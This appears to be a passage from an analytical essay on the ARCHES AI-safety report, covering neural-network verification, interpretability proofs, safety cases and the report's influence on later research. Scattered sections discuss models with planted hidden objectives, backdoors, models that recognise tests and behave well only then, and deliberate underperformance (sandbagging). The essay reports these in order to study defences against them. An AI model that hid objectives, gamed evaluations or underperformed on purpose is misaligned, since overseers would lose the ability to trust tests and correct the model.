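ARCHES proposes using transparency to detect planned deception. Researchers could test this with models like the one in which Marks and colleagues planted a hidden objective. They could give assessors a mix of altered and unaltered models and ask for the probability that each has a hidden objective. They could then score the estimates, because they would have the correct answers they now lack, at least for planted objectives. The scores would still be a poor guide to how well assessors could judge a system that can tell such a test from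 a real decision about its release.

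## What formal verification has achieved

A formal proof would avoid part of this difficulty because it covers every input its assumptions allow, including inputs nobody has tried, while tests and forecasts depend on how a system behaves when people assess it. Researchers can now prove far more about neural networks than they could in 2020, and AI models have become very good at writing proofs. But proofs about networks still concern fairly small systems and narrow statements, and nobody has written down the statement that Direction 3 needed.

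### What a verifier proves

A neural-network verifier starts with a network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the output. It tries to prove that the condition holds for every allowed input, or else to find a counterexample, meaning an input that breaks it. Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Because ReLU turns negative inputs into zero, y is the distance of x from zero and never exceeds 1. Suppose someone wants to prove that y ≤ 1.5. Trying x = −1, 0 and 1 gives y = 1, 0 and 1, which fits the claim but leaves the values of x in between untested.

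The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of possible values at each step of the network. Since x lies between −1 and 1, each of the two ReLU terms lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 1.5, because the method treats the two terms as independent even though they can never both be 1.

The verifier can now split the problem at x = 0. If x is at least 0, the second term is zero and y ≤ 1. If x is at most 0, the first term is zero and again y ≤ 1. Both halves satisfy the claim, so it holds everywhere. This method, called branch-and-bound, computes bounds, splits the problem wherever they are too loose, and repeats. Given enough time, it always reaches an answer for a ReLU network, but the number of pieces can double with every unit it splits.

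Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain how a method called CROWN replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. When the input to a unit lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the upper line is

ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l) / (u − l)

In the example l is −1 and u is 1, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels and y ≤ 1 follows without any splitting. CROWN proves the bound here because both lines are still functions of the same x. The lines are not exact, though, since the first one allows a value of 0.5 at x = 0, where ReLU(x) is 0. In a deep network such gaps add up, and the verifier has to split. The leading tools adjust the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds, then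 work through thousands of split cases at once on a graphics processor.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one.

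The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 92%, followed by PyRAT with 79%. A deliberately simple tool, which one of the organizers entered as a baseline, solved 46%. The sets varied greatly in difficulty:

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turn advice follows given rules | 186 of 186 |
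| Sentence classification | 4,000 | Label is the same throughout a region | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives small pixel changes | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 36 of 45 |

The sentence problems make up almost a third of the total and slightly inflate the overall figure of 94%, which would be 91% without them. For the traffic signs, all 36 answers were counterexamples, so no tool proved any of those networks safe.

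Verification tools have become much faster on the aircraft problems, which use the networks of about 300 units on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex in 2017. Their tests took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem, and many took only a few seconds. Faster hardware explains some of the improvement, but better bounds and better splitting account for much of it.

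A two-person team at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Vibecheck finished ahead of tools that specialists had developed for years and was one of the few entrants with no penalties for incorrect answers. AI assistance is therefore already making verification tools easier to build.

The properties are much narrower than "safe". One set concerns whether a classifier still recognizes indoor objects when a camera moves slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimeter. The sentence problems come closer to the safety of chatbots, because some involve people asking whether they are talking to a robot. Their creators wrote many variations of each sentence, used a language model to turn every variation into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the lists. The tools then checked whether a small classifier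 gives every point in the box the same label. The two leading tools proved this in 418 of the 1,080 problems and found counterexamples in the other 662. Even a proof doesn't cover the language model or a new variation that falls outside the box.

A verifier's verdict is also less secure than a mathematical proof that anyone can check. The competition does not yet require tools to output proofs that another program can check, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Rounding is another problem, because many methods reason about exact numbers while computers run networks with rounded ones. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke a condition only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, with both counted as correct. The 2026 rules mostly remove this conflict, but verdicts in cases very close to the boundary can still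 depend on how a particular machine rounds. Critch and Krueger had recommended keeping the trusted software small for this kind of reason.

### Why language models are harder

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, slightly more than GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, but one with a trillion parameters would be about 7,000 times as large as the competition's largest network.

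Memory is one obstacle to verifying large networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units fill about 4 gigabytes before the verifier computes anything. Spreading the stored weights over two graphics processors reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks without changing the bounds. Spreading the calculation as well cut memory use by half but made some bounds useless, with errors of about 750 in a six-layer network. During branch-and-bound, most of the memory went to the adjustable slopes, which neither method was designed to spread.

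A network's design matters as well as its size. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved every problem about the image classifier with 138 million parameters but only 62% of those about vision transformers with fewer than 80,000, although the organizers had allowed a simplified design with two or three layers. Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and straight lines approximate such products poorly.

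The inputs also differ, because a small change to an image stays inside a simple box of pixel values, while the set of all possible prompts has no such shape. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of prompts grows exponentially with their length. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens. In the worst case, a verifier that can only run the model and observe its outputs would have to try them all. Practical verification therefore needs a set of prompts with some structure, such as every sentence that fits a given pattern.

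Researchers have begun to prove properties of parts of real language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies formal bounds to the attention mechanism in GPT-2's first two layers. For tiny changes to the input, its method certified 48% of the cases in the second layer, compared with 0.2% for CROWN. However, GPT-2 has 12 layers, and the loose bounds from each layer make the next one harder to certify.

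### Turning explanations into proofs

Understanding how a network works could help researchers shorten proofs about it. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 very small transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. The obvious way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every input. With four positions and 64 possible numbers, that takes about 17 million runs, and each extra position multiplies the total by 64. An explanation of how the model works can replace many of those runs. For example, if researchers can prove that the model pays much more attention to larger numbers, they can bound its error for a whole group of inputs at once.

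Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the model, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. This gives interpretability researchers a way to score explanations, which they badly need. The obstacle was the part of each model that no explanation covered. A proof has to use the worst case for every unexplained error, so many small errors that nearly cancel in practice may add up to a useless bound.

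Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a verifier to check interpretability tools. For sparse autoencoders and transcoders, they bounded the largest difference between the original computation and its readable substitute over all the changes that synonyms could make to a sentence. A substitute is δ-equivalent to the original if no output differs by more than δ under any of these changes.

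For GPT-2, the differences were large and grew in the later layers. Special training cut the proven upper bound for one autoencoder by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features were certain to stay in the top 20 when someone rephrased the sentence. Ladner and Althoff think this is partly due to GPT-2 itself, because replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's next-word prediction in 21% of cases. Their verifier can't yet trace a sentence through the whole model. Instead, they build a separate region of activations at each layer from examples, so the proofs don't combine into a guarantee about the model.

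The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants explanations that work without worst-case proofs. Its researchers try to predict a network's behavior by reasoning about its structure instead of running it many times. In the example above, if x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, each ReLU term averages 1/4, so y averages 1/2. This calculation requires no sampling, but it doesn't give the largest possible y. For a large network, the reasoning would have to be approximate, and a new discovery about the structure could change the estimate.

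ARC hopes to use such explanations to predict when a model will stop behaving well in new conditions, for example if it gives truthful answers only because it detects that it is in training. Paul Christiano, who runs ARC, puts the chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. If the approach works, it would serve much of Direction 3's purpose, but with a reasoned estimate instead of a proof.

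### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues wanted to prove claims about an AI system's effects on the world, using the world model, specification and verifier described earlier. They thought tests could never be enough, for several reasons. OpenAI had evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing what triggers it. And a system that recognizes a test might behave well only during the test.

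Dalrymple and colleagues admit that testing can support a numerical claim in simple cases. In their example, a car drives a million miles without a human having to intervene, and they conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That is slightly too generous, because a car that fails once in a million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of such a clean record. The usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about three per million miles. As they note, even that figure would no longer apply if other drivers became more aggressive around autonomous cars.

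Their hardest requirement is that the world model should cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification, and overestimate those effects where possible. Overestimating keeps the proof valid, but as with the interval bounds in the small example, the verifier won't be able to approve anything useful if the model allows for too much. If the model leaves something out, the verifier may approve a dangerous system.

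Formal guarantees are more realistic in areas that engineers already understand well. In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a program that Dalrymple designed. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would check an AI system's proposed actions against a formal model of one area, such as an electricity grid. Engineers have good equations for power flows and agreed limits on voltage, so they can say quite precisely what the gatekeeper should prevent. There are no comparable equations for a general assistant that writes to millions of people. No frontier developer has publicly based a release on this kind of guarantee.

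Where a proof is out of reach, or nobody can define harm formally, Dalrymple and colleagues would also accept a weaker guarantee, an estimated upper limit on the probability of harm that approaches a reliable limit with more computation. This makes their program more practical, but people would again have to trust a probability that nobody can check against past releases.

### Proofs are easier to write, but specifications are not

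Proofs have become much easier to produce. In November 2026 OpenAI settled how many arithmetic operations the Fourier transform needs, a question about one of the most widely used algorithms in computing. Andreas Maier described the result that December in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*. In the standard model for such questions, the best possible method takes about n√(log n) operations for n numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AI also produced the computer-checked proofs of nine open conjectures that Khaitan and colleagues reported in August.

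Proving software correct used to take a lot of work. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The success rate ranged from 27% in Lean to 82% in Dafny, a language that automates more of the work. Those models are now out of date, so AI can probably do better today.

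Such proofs can make AI systems safer without analyzing the neural network itself. Suppose an assistant can send email only through a small program that first asks for a person's approval. Someone can prove that the program never sends an unapproved message, and the proof holds regardless of the model's size or goals. The assistant could still write a misleading email and persuade the person to approve it, because the proof leaves the difficult judgment of what is misleading to that person.

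The Fourier transform shows what a good specification looks like. It turns the numbers x_0 to x_{n−1} into new numbers

X_k = Σ_j x_j e^(−2πijk/n)

where i is the square root of −1. Mathematicians agree on this definition, and it fits on one line. Anyone who trusts Lean and understands the statement can accept the result without reading the proof. Nobody has a similar line for "does not endanger humanity", so a powerful proof-writing system would have nothing to prove.

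Researchers have better languages for writing specifications than they had in 2020. In 2026 the competition introduced a format that can describe conditions involving nonlinear functions and relations between several networks. Every set of problems in the main track now has a version in this format. But a better language helps only when researchers already know what they want to specify.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building on existing theories of harm and causation, defining harm separately for each setting, or using many specifications at once, some learned from data. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, doubts that this can succeed for alignment in general. People disagree about the goal, their behavior is incomplete evidence of what they want, and their values change over time, partly because of AI. Großmann also gives an example in which the goal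 is clear but the facts are not. An AI system helps a drug company improve how a protein binds, which seems harmless. Later, a new pathogen is found to rely on a very similar interaction, so the same help could now be used to cause harm.

One reply is that people could agree on a fair procedure for choosing principles, even if they never agree on values. Großmann finds this more plausible than a single correct set of values but objects that somebody would still have to define "fair". The objection seems right, but it is less damaging than it sounds. Engineers can certify aircraft without settling what a good life is, because regulators have agreed on a list of failures to prevent. Preventing extinction is also a much narrower goal than satisfying everyone's values. But no list of ways to cause extinction can be complete, and a very capable system might find one that was left out.

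AI can help draft specifications too, but a computer can check only whether a proof matches its specification, not whether the specification matches what people meant. Ladner and Althoff give a simple example of how this can fail. An interpretability tool that shows the same harmless features whatever the model is doing would get a perfect score for stability when someone rephrases a sentence, but it would be worthless to a safety auditor. So they also required the tool to match the model's computation. They could see the flaw because the requirement was short. A flaw like this would be much easier to miss in a specification of several thousand lines written by an AI.

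### The argument that verification is impossible

Großmann collects several mathematical limits on verifying alignment. No algorithm can decide every interesting property of every program, even with unlimited time. For ordinary ReLU networks, an algorithm can always find the answer in principle, but checking even simple properties is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. According to Großmann, Agarwal (2026) shows that deciding whether a system has a given alignment property on all inputs is NP-hard for simple networks and undecidable for designs that can run any program. A finite number of tests also cannot settle the question when the possible inputs are unlimited.

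These results rule out a procedure that works for every system, but developers only need to verify one system, and they can choose which one to build. Klein and colleagues couldn't have verified an arbitrary program either, but they wrote seL4 with the proof in mind. Similarly, the neural network verification problem is NP-complete, but the best tool in the competition solved 94% of the cases. Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified goals can be achieved under restricted conditions, and says that worst-case results don't make every restricted property hard to verify.

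But the restrictions reduce accuracy. The competition included classifiers that one of the organizers had trained to be easy to verify. On a standard set of small images, one such network labelled 84% correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66% would keep their correct label after very small pixel changes. For a network trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures fell to 57% and 35%. A company competing to sell the most capable model is unlikely to accept that loss unless regulators or customers insist.

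The restricted conditions also have to hold after release, when a system may have billions of conversations. If a proof limited the chance of serious failure to one in a million per conversation, a service with a billion conversations a day could still have 1,000 serious failures a day. Großmann adds that many systems, each aligned on its own, can still cause harm through competition and feedback between them. ARCHES put those problems under later directions, so they don't count against Direction 3, but they limit what its success could achieve.

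### Safety cases without much formal proof

No developer is publicly known to have released a frontier model because of a formal proof about its behavior, and current tools could not have supplied one. Anthropic's system cards, for example, rely on tests, partial inspection and judgment. The safety case is the closest thing to Direction 3's intended use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute has published sketches and templates for them.

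One kind of argument in this literature is that a system is unable to cause a certain harm. For a serious cyberattack, the evidence would be tests in which the model failed at steps the attack requires. If the model cannot complete a necessary step, it cannot carry out the attack. Nearly all the uncertainty is about whether the tests show a real inability. A model that deliberately underperforms, as OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra could when told to, would make the evidence misleading, though the logic would still hold.

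Writing out the argument is still worthwhile, as Critch and Krueger said of bridges. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard calculation for two safeguards that fail independently. If each misses one attack in 100, together they miss one in 10,000. That figure depends on the failures being independent. If one attack in 1,000 gets past both safeguards for the same reason, and each still misses one in 100 overall, together they miss about one in 900. Once the assumption is written down, a reviewer can ask whether the two safeguards are copies of the same AI model.

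Feakins and colleagues, who work in traditional safety engineering, think that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without enough of the method. Their main complaint is that in most of these sketches the developer argues that a model is safe to release only after building and testing it. In aviation, the argument begins with the design and continues until the aircraft goes out of service. An aircraft is safe because of how engineers designed and built it, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. A similar safety case for AI would also have to justify choices about training data, training methods and the organization itself.

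Feakins and colleagues also find faults in the arguments of safety cases. One published sketch concludes from test results that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why the results support that conclusion. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes a safety case to confirm a decision it has already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

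The criticism about timing is convincing, and it also applies to ARCHES, which focused on the decision to release. But better safety engineering would not by itself make these arguments more formal. Aircraft engineers can rely on well-tested theories of materials and airflow. AI developers have no comparable theory of how training produces a model's aims, so even a very thorough AI safety case would still depend mostly on experiments.

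### Whether to keep some specifications secret

ARCHES advised developers of high-stakes systems to keep some safety criteria out of the design process and use them only for the final decision. The verification competition shows why independent checks matter. The creators of the vision-transformer problems had removed nearly all the cases for which they could find counterexamples. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the runner-up reported 123. ACT may be better at this kind of network, but it received ten penalties on other sets, and a tool that answered "proved" every time would probably have got the same result here. Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may fail to expose unsound tools.

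Another set, SoundnessBench, has public problems with counterexamples that its creators deliberately hid from the usual search methods. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth overall, received eight penalties on this set, and even α,β-CROWN received one.

Further evidence comes from a 2026 experiment, described by Großmann, in which Deckenbach and colleagues trained language models on texts about how safety evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, probably because they had become better at recognizing a test. Critch and Krueger worried that human developers would design for the published criteria, but they did not discuss the possibility that the system itself would read about those criteria. That possibility is now a good reason to keep some tests out of the training data.

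The advice is less convincing for formal proofs than for tests. If developers know which 1,000 prompts a test contains, they can fix those and nothing else. They can't cheat this way when a network must be proven to satisfy y ≤ 1.5 for every allowed x, even if they know the requirement in advance. Publishing the specification even helps, since developers can train networks to satisfy it, as they did for the image classifiers. But they can still satisfy the specification while ignoring everything it leaves out, like the robot vacuum cleaner that keeps dumping dirt and cleaning it up again.

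So it makes more sense to publish the properties a developer proves and keep separate, secret tests for harms those properties might miss. Outsiders could then inspect the assumptions behind the proof. The secret tests would be most useful if they were held by an evaluator who doesn't work for the developer. The evaluator would have to replace them regularly, because the developer learns something about the tests each time a model is rejected.

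## Tracing ARCHES's influence on later work

Resemblance alone can't show whether the developers who now inspect models before release, or write safety cases, got the idea from ARCHES. Better evidence might come from the references, acknowledgements and wording of later work, or from the careers of the people involved.

### How much a citation is worth

Authors sometimes cite works they have barely read because a co-author or reviewer suggested them. They also leave out works that shaped their thinking years earlier. A citation is therefore useful evidence only to the extent that people cite a source more often when they have drawn on it:

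odds of influence after looking = odds before × P(what you found | influence) / P(what you found | no influence)

In an example with invented numbers, 70% of papers that drew on ARCHES cite it, as do 10% of papers on the same topic that didn't draw on it. If the chance that a paper drew on ARCHES was 20% before anyone checked its references, finding a citation raises that chance to about 64%, and finding none lowers it to about 8%. A missing citation is therefore evidence against influence, but it doesn't rule influence out or show that nobody on the team had read ARCHES.

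A missing citation means more when the authors probably knew of ARCHES and cited similar works. A citation for a particular argument is better evidence of influence than one in a list of related reading.

### Where four later works cite ARCHES

Four later works cover much of the same ground. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) listed safety problems for machine-learning researchers about a year after ARCHES. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposed a way for researchers to assess how their own work affects existential risk. Dalrymple and colleagues set out guaranteed safe AI in 2024. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what interpretability researchers still have to solve.

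| Work | Subject of the passage | Closest direction | Cites ARCHES there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Hidden abilities and backdoors | 1 | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Calibration | 2 | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Proofs of robustness | 3 | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Related research agendas | None in particular | Yes |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika | Whole paper | None in particular | No |
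| Dalrymple and colleagues | Whole paper | 3 | No |
| Sharkey and colleagues | Monitoring and auditing a model's internals | 1 | No |
| Sharkey and colleagues | Formal verification | 3 | Yes |
| Sharkey and colleagues | General value of interpretability | 1, loosely | Yes |

The 2021 citation is for ARCHES's "extensive commentary on safety research directions" and its discussion of systems with several stakeholders. Neither reason concerns transparency, calibrated confidence or formal verification in particular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that some of their themes extend those in Amodei and colleagues' 2016 list, but they don't say this about ARCHES.

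ARCHES may have influenced what Hendrycks and his coauthors wrote about calibration. They wanted calibrated models so that the people monitoring a system would know when to overrule it, which is close to ARCHES's more modest use for calibration. Three of the eight papers they cite on improving calibration are also among the seven that ARCHES cites. But almost any survey of the subject would include two of those three, the 2017 papers by Guo and colleagues and by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. Hendrycks had also published work on detecting a classifier's mistakes in 2017, so he hardly needed ARCHES to find the topic.

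Hendrycks and colleagues do credit a research agenda, published in 2018 by Jan Leike, Krueger and four others, with pointing out the importance of uncertainty estimation. Krueger therefore gets some recognition on the subject of Direction 2, but for work published two years before ARCHES.

Sharkey and colleagues cite ARCHES for the goal of formal verification, which they describe as proving that a system has a desired property on every input in a given distribution. For progress towards that goal, they cite later experiments on very small networks. They cite ARCHES once more, for the broad claim that interpretability could advance the science of AI and help people control it.

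The review doesn't cite ARCHES where it discusses checking a model's internals for signs of danger, the part closest to Direction 1. For the idea of evaluating models this way, it cites Evan Hubinger's 2023 proposal for "understanding-based" evaluations and a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues. It also describes a more ambitious aim, showing that a network contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately misbehave. Critch and Krueger wanted developers to establish something very similar before release, but the review attributes the aim to Olah in 2023.

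Sharkey and colleagues cite ARCHES twice, each time together with the paper on guaranteed safe AI and a 2023 paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. Tegmark is an author of both papers and of the review. One of the review's nearly thirty contributors may have supplied the same group of references in both places, so the two citations could reflect one person's reading. That would make them weaker evidence that interpretability researchers in general were using ARCHES.

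The lack of a citation to ARCHES in the paper on guaranteed safe AI is more informative. Dalrymple and colleagues cite the 2016 list of safety problems and Nick Bostrom's 2002 article on human extinction, so they weren't avoiding research agendas or the subject of extinction. Russell, one of their core authors, had written a paper with Critch the year before, so someone on the team very likely knew about ARCHES.

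Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple thank the hosts of the 2023 Bletchley summit, a meeting in Britain on AI safety, where they learned how similar their agendas were. They call this "a key causal factor" in their paper's creation. Dalrymple also thanks Eric Drexler for a 2023 proposal to divide an AI system into separate parts that specify a problem, solve it and check the solution. Neither account mentions ARCHES, and Critch and Krueger are not thanked in the acknowledgements of any of the four works.

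### Influence through people

Krueger has continued to work on the subjects of the first three directions. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Samyak Jain, Krueger and others, which found that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) can hide an ability without removing it, so that small changes bring it back. This matters for ARCHES's problem of unrecognized prepotence because a developer could wrongly believe that training had removed a dangerous ability. Sharkey and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper on safety cases for advanced AI by Joshua Clymer, Krueger and two others.

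The largest of these projects is *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, April 2024), an agenda that sets out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. Krueger is the last of its 42 authors and had an advisory role. The lead author, Usman Anwar, was Krueger's doctoral student at the University of Cambridge.

Anwar and colleagues divide their challenges into scientific understanding of language models, methods for developing and deploying them, and problems that are partly social. They don't use ARCHES's grid, so the structure of their agenda doesn't support treating it as ARCHES's successor. Any citation of ARCHES in the agenda is also weaker evidence of influence than one from an outsider, because an author who cites his own earlier report hasn't shown that it persuaded anyone else.

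Krueger's interests could explain both ARCHES and the later papers. Before ARCHES, Krueger had co-written the 2018 agenda and a 2016 paper on how a learning system should decide when to ask for costly feedback, which ARCHES cites under Direction 2. Krueger might have gone on to study fine-tuning and safety cases without writing ARCHES.

To separate the report's influence from Krueger's own, one could ask his collaborators what brought them to the subject, or look for an idea that appears in ARCHES and in the later papers but not in his earlier work. The safety-case paper contains the best candidate, since ARCHES had argued for making safety arguments before release, as is done for bridges. But safety cases were decades old by then, and the paper's lead author, Clymer, had no part in ARCHES. Writing a report of more than a hundred pages may also have changed what Krueger chose to work on,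 though outsiders have no good way to measure that.

Personal connections also weaken the evidence from citations by people who had no part in ARCHES. Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt, who wrote the 2021 agenda with two others, had already written a paper with Critch on teaching AI systems about human values. Casper, who co-wrote the interpretability review, had worked with Krueger on two papers. All three could have learned about ARCHES from its authors. That would still count as influence, but their citations show little about how far ARCHES reached beyond its authors' circle.

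### What readers took from it

Early publicity for ARCHES mostly concerned its general framework. CHAI announced the report in two short paragraphs that explain prepotence and mention the 29 directions without describing any of them. A reader's post on the forum LessWrong, *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, also begins with prepotence.

Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter*, which many safety researchers used to keep up with new work, featured ARCHES in its 103rd issue. The summary left out the research directions, so people who relied on it would not have learned what ARCHES said about transparency, calibration or verification. A commenter under the LessWrong post *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* explained that including the directions would have made the summary too long, and that the introduction and categories seemed more important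 for most readers. Another commenter was most interested in "AI pollution", a scenario in which people lose control because nobody coordinates the development of dangerous systems.

The word "prepotent" hasn't caught on much. Hendrycks et al. and Sharkey et al. don't use it where they cite ARCHES, and Hendrycks and Mazeika write about "strong AI" instead.

The term "existential safety" has spread much more widely. Since 2021 the Future of Life Institute, which had interviewed Critch about ARCHES, has offered doctoral fellowships in "AI existential safety". It also grades AI companies on existential safety in its AI Safety Index. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, uses the term for preventing risks "comparable to or greater than human extinction in terms of their moral significance". That closely follows the definition in Critch's essay of November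 2020, which is broader than the one in ARCHES. Critch and Krueger therefore probably deserve some credit for the term's use, but the essay may have done as much as ARCHES to spread it. Because the term covers the whole subject, its spread doesn't show that anyone took up a particular direction.

ARCHES's names for types of risk are less reliable evidence of its influence. One of them is "human enfeeblement", in which people hand over so much to machines that they lose the ability to manage without them. Hendrycks and Mazeika list "enfeeblement" among eight hazards and compare it to the film *WALL-E*. They don't cite ARCHES, although Hendrycks had cited it the year before. Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* had already discussed enfeeblement and mentioned the same film, so they may have taken the idea from there instead.

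### Absorbed or overtaken

A defender of ARCHES could say that its first three directions became so familiar that people stopped citing it as their source. The sociologist Robert K. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation" in the 1968 edition of *Social Theory and Social Structure*. Few people who use Bayes's theorem cite Thomas Bayes, for example, though he clearly influenced their work.

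One can test this by looking at how citations change over time. If a field absorbed an idea from ARCHES, early papers that used the idea should often cite ARCHES, and later papers should do so less and less. If the field overtook ARCHES, even the early papers should rarely cite it. What matters is the share of papers that cite the source:

share citing the source = papers that use the idea and cite the source / papers that use the idea

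Suppose that 40 papers use an idea in 2021 and 400 use it in 2025, and that 20 cite its source in each year. The share citing the source falls from 50% to 5%, as expected with incorporation. For an overtaken source, the figures might be 0 of 40 in 2021 and 4 of 400, or 1%, in 2025. The two cases look almost the same by 2025, so the early papers matter most for telling them apart.

Incorporation also requires that the idea originated with the source. All three topics are older than ARCHES, so it could only apply to what ARCHES added, such as using a calibrated probability of alignment to decide whether to release a system.

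The two papers from 2021 and 2022 show little sign of having incorporated ARCHES's ideas. The 2021 agenda contains several ideas close to those in ARCHES. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted tools for inspecting models to find unexpected abilities, and they warned that a system rewarded for human approval might learn to deceive people. But they didn't cite ARCHES for either idea. To show that a system might evade its monitors, they described simulated organisms that "played dead" when observed and the cars that Volkswagen designed to cheat emissions tests. The agenda cited ARCHES for something else, so it would have been a natural place to credit ARCHES for these ideas if researchers had taken them from it.

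The best case for incorporation is ARCHES's warnings about side effects, which Critch and Krueger offered as part of a "highly rudimentary methodology" for assessing research. Two years later, Hendrycks and Mazeika also warned that safety work can bring dangers closer. They asked researchers to measure whether a safety method also makes models more capable in general, and to favor methods that improve safety without doing so. Hendrycks might have absorbed this idea from ARCHES and no longer thought of it as the source.

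But both papers had older sources to draw on. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite Bostrom's 2002 article for the idea of advancing safety faster than capabilities. Critch and Krueger quote at length from a 2018 proposal by Brent Hecht and colleagues that peer reviewers should require computer scientists to discuss the possible harms of their work. Hendrycks and Mazeika also complain that the literature lacks "a grounded discussion of risk", so they evidently didn't think ARCHES had provided one.

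For transparency, early papers are an incomplete record because much of the safety-minded work appeared on blogs and forums, where people are less careful about citing sources. A full test would also have to count links to ARCHES in those posts. If many early posts on inspecting models linked to it on that topic, the case that this work incorporated ideas from ARCHES would be much stronger.

The order of the citations on formal verification doesn't fit the idea that later work incorporated ARCHES. Dalrymple and colleagues didn't cite ARCHES in their 2024 paper, but Sharkey and colleagues' 2025 review cited the two together for verification. A likely explanation is that guaranteed safe AI had made the goal prominent again, and someone writing the review remembered that Critch and Krueger had stated it earlier.

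## What would have happened without ARCHES

We can't observe what would have happened if Critch and Krueger had never published ARCHES, so we can't measure directly what difference it made. Even a researcher who took an idea straight from ARCHES might have got it from a colleague a month later. But Critch and Krueger both said in 2020 what they expected other people to do anyway, and later events show how accurate those expectations were.

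### What the authors expected

In his November 2020 essay, Critch scored ten research areas for helpfulness and neglect. An area is neglected if it gets little work relative to its value, and one more researcher usually makes a bigger difference there than in a crowded area. For neglect, he gave interpretability 8 out of 10 for 2015 and 6 for 2020, and forecast 2 for 2030. He expected an equally large fall between 2020 and 2030 in only one other area, the training of several AI systems that interact. Calibration and formal verification were not on his list.

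Critch expected interpretability to become "a crucial bottleneck" for many companies' product development, which would give them a reason to pay for it. Rohin Shah, summarizing Critch's views in his newsletter, placed transparency between two other kinds of work. Companies already had strong reasons to make single systems reliable, while nobody was responsible for preventing harms that arise among many organizations, such as a patient's huge medical bill caused by several offices each failing to send a form. Transparency wasn't profitable yet but probably would be soon. Critch therefore advised researchers equally suited to all three to work on problems with many stakeholders first, then transparency, then reliability.

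Critch also expected companies to face what he called governance demand, meaning social and political pressure to bring about or avoid some large-scale effect. Lawmakers rarely require what looks technically impossible. A company can say that nobody could meet a requirement if the necessary technique is ten years of research away, but this is harder to say if the technique already exists. On this argument, early research can be valuable even in an area that companies will eventually fund, because it lets governments make demands sooner.

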